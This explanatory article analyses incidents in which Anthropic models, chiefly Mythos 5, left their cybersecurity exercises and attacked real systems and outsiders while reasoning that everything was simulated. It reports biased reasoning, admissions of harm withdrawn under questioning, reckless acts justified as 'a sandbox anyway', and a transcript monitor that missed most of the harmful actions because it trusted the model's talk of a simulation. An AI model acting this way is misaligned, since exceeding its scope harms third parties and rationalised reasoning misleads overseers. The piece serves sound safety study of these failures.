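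The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but a second misconfiguration blocked the command, and seven later attempts also failed. It then entered a machine that belonged to outsiders. The model treated such machines as part of the exercise in about 87% of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might be unrelated in only 1%. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* that the model was "fundamentally confused about what is happening".

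### Discarding cues one at a time

Explaining away a cue resembles discarding an outlier as noise, though this comparison is an interpretation that Anthropic does not make. Ignoring one odd reading among thousands is usually right, but Wilson's editing procedure deleted both cartons from the chiller drawer because it checked each one separately against its neighbours. A model that has read "no internet access" and then worked for hours inside an exercise can likewise dismiss each sign of a real system separately.

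Suppose the instruction leaves a 1% chance that the internet is real, and the model then sees five independent cues, each four times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. One cue raises the chance to about 4%. All five together multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which raises the chance to about 91%. A model that dismisses each cue before looking at the next restarts from 1% each time and never gets above about 4%.

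Real cues are not independent, however. A very thorough simulation would have genuine-looking certificates, working websites and busy strangers together, so five such cues may be little better evidence than one. Mythos 5 called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". That hypothesis can explain almost any evidence, but someone would have had to build a copy of much of the internet for a single exercise. Each new working website should have made that less plausible.

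Unlike an editing rule, which discards odd examples whichever way they point, the internal research model kept the cues that favoured a simulation. Averaging does not remove a one-sided error like this. In its reasoning, the model labelled 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulated one, with most of the rest ambiguous. When Anthropic showed the same items to a separate copy of the model, that copy judged that 66% pointed to the real internet.

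### Was the belief reasonable?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the false instruction had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to take real systems for simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. There are good reasons for this view. Designers make such exercises realistic on purpose, so a realistic target is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The prompt had also asked the models to attack a system.

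The models did respond when the evidence was unambiguous. In one set of replays, Anthropic added a line saying the connection led to a live machine on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Opus 4.7 ignored a record showing that the company had existed for years, but stopped completely when given a note from the operator forbidding access.

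By September Anthropic had changed its view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, had already named similar faults alongside the security failure.

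In a test described in the September post, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in its reasoning. But the copies had not seen the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may come from the model trusting that statement during the incident, as a sensible reader would also have done.

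The change in the model's answers over time is harder to reconcile with an honest mistake. Anthropic paused replays at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time. This fell to about 15% by action 250, out of nearly 1,900, and to near zero when it published the package. Its belief in the simulation grew stronger as signs of a real internet accumulated, when a reasonable belief should have weakened.

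Even a sincere and fairly well-founded belief that the target was part of an exercise would not have been enough to decide whether to continue. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. On that estimate, stopping has a 95% chance of needlessly giving up an exercise, and continuing has a 5% chance of harming outsiders. Stopping is therefore the better choice if the harm is more than 19 times as bad as a failed exercise.

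### Reasoning towards a finished task

On the second reading, the models were already inclined to continue and used the idea of a simulation to justify it. The strongest support comes from replays in which Anthropic changed the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as before.

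When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases, saying that everything was certainly simulated, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In the replay with the 5% estimate, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. It admitted possible harm more often in what the researchers described as a private note (27%, against 13%).

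The other models' behaviour also suggests that an impossible task created pressure to continue. In one test, when the researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Without that option, it did not attack targets when it had clear evidence that they were real, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated.

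A model may also continue doing something simply because it has already been doing it. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. If three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision, it stopped in only 40%. Its recent text was full of steps towards the attack, and another such step resembled that text more than stopping did.

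The evidence doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew it was wrong, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words produced the phrase "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning mentioned a simulation. But these tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

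### When training consists of simulations

The third reading is based on the models' training. According to Anthropic, many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may lean towards assuming it is in one whenever it is unsure. If nearly every website a model has used was a mock-up, a real one looks like another mock-up. Careless behaviour does no damage on a mock-up, so unless the designers penalise it, a reckless model can earn the same reward as a cautious one, just as a CoinRun agent could earn the same reward by heading for the wall as by heading for the coin.

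Anthropic found examples of this in Mythos 5's training records. In about 0.025% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". The environment was in fact simulated each time. The episodes came mainly from a subset of tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen. In some of those tasks, a fault made the intended solution unavailable, much as two of the models in the incidents had lost their targets.

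But this behaviour became rarer as the training of Mythos 5 went on, which we would not expect if training had been rewarding it. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in ways the designers did not intend, is another possible cause, but eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company has not confirmed it.

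There is better evidence that training can reduce the problem. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible by design, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. The company left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. It trained another copy from the same midpoint in training, with more tasks that teach such limits. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the model at the midpoint.

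The three explanations can all be partly true. A false instruction and a history of simulations would make the wrong conclusion easy to reach, and the wish to finish would make it hard to give up. These causes need different fixes, since an accurate prompt would remove the false instruction but not the other two.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so readers can check what Mythos 5 wrote and did. In July, the company withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved. The replays and internal measurements come from Anthropic alone, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages.

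METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. On 5 November 2026, it published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation.

There is outside evidence for a similar incident in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Nobody had left that connection open by mistake, so the July explanation does not easily apply.

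Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated the test in simulation. They report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These findings agree with those from Anthropic's replays. The problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

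Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in replays from one point in the AISI transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Those two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true in these tests. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting this behaviour as evidence of a fault, because a model that excuses harm this way may be wrong the next time it decides an environment is fake.

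Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the newer models' results come from this or from better training.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first transcripts that suggested internet access. It has since added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In Anthropic's tests, these monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. eSecurity Planet reports that outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use hardened environments.

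A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. When Anthropic ran one of its transcript-review systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it took the model's talk of a simulation to mean that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But the same system caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it caused, so removing the reasoning would not always help. Anthropic says it is working to make the system more robust and is running an additional monitor in the meantime.

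Anthropic has also repaired or removed many of the faulty training tasks and is adding more tasks in which the right response is to stop. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that showed signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. They now do, and Anthropic is adapting other tests to cover impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns, and several agents working together. It expects that other gaps remain. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that the published assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.2, includes a section on whether the model will publish harmful content to public software registries.
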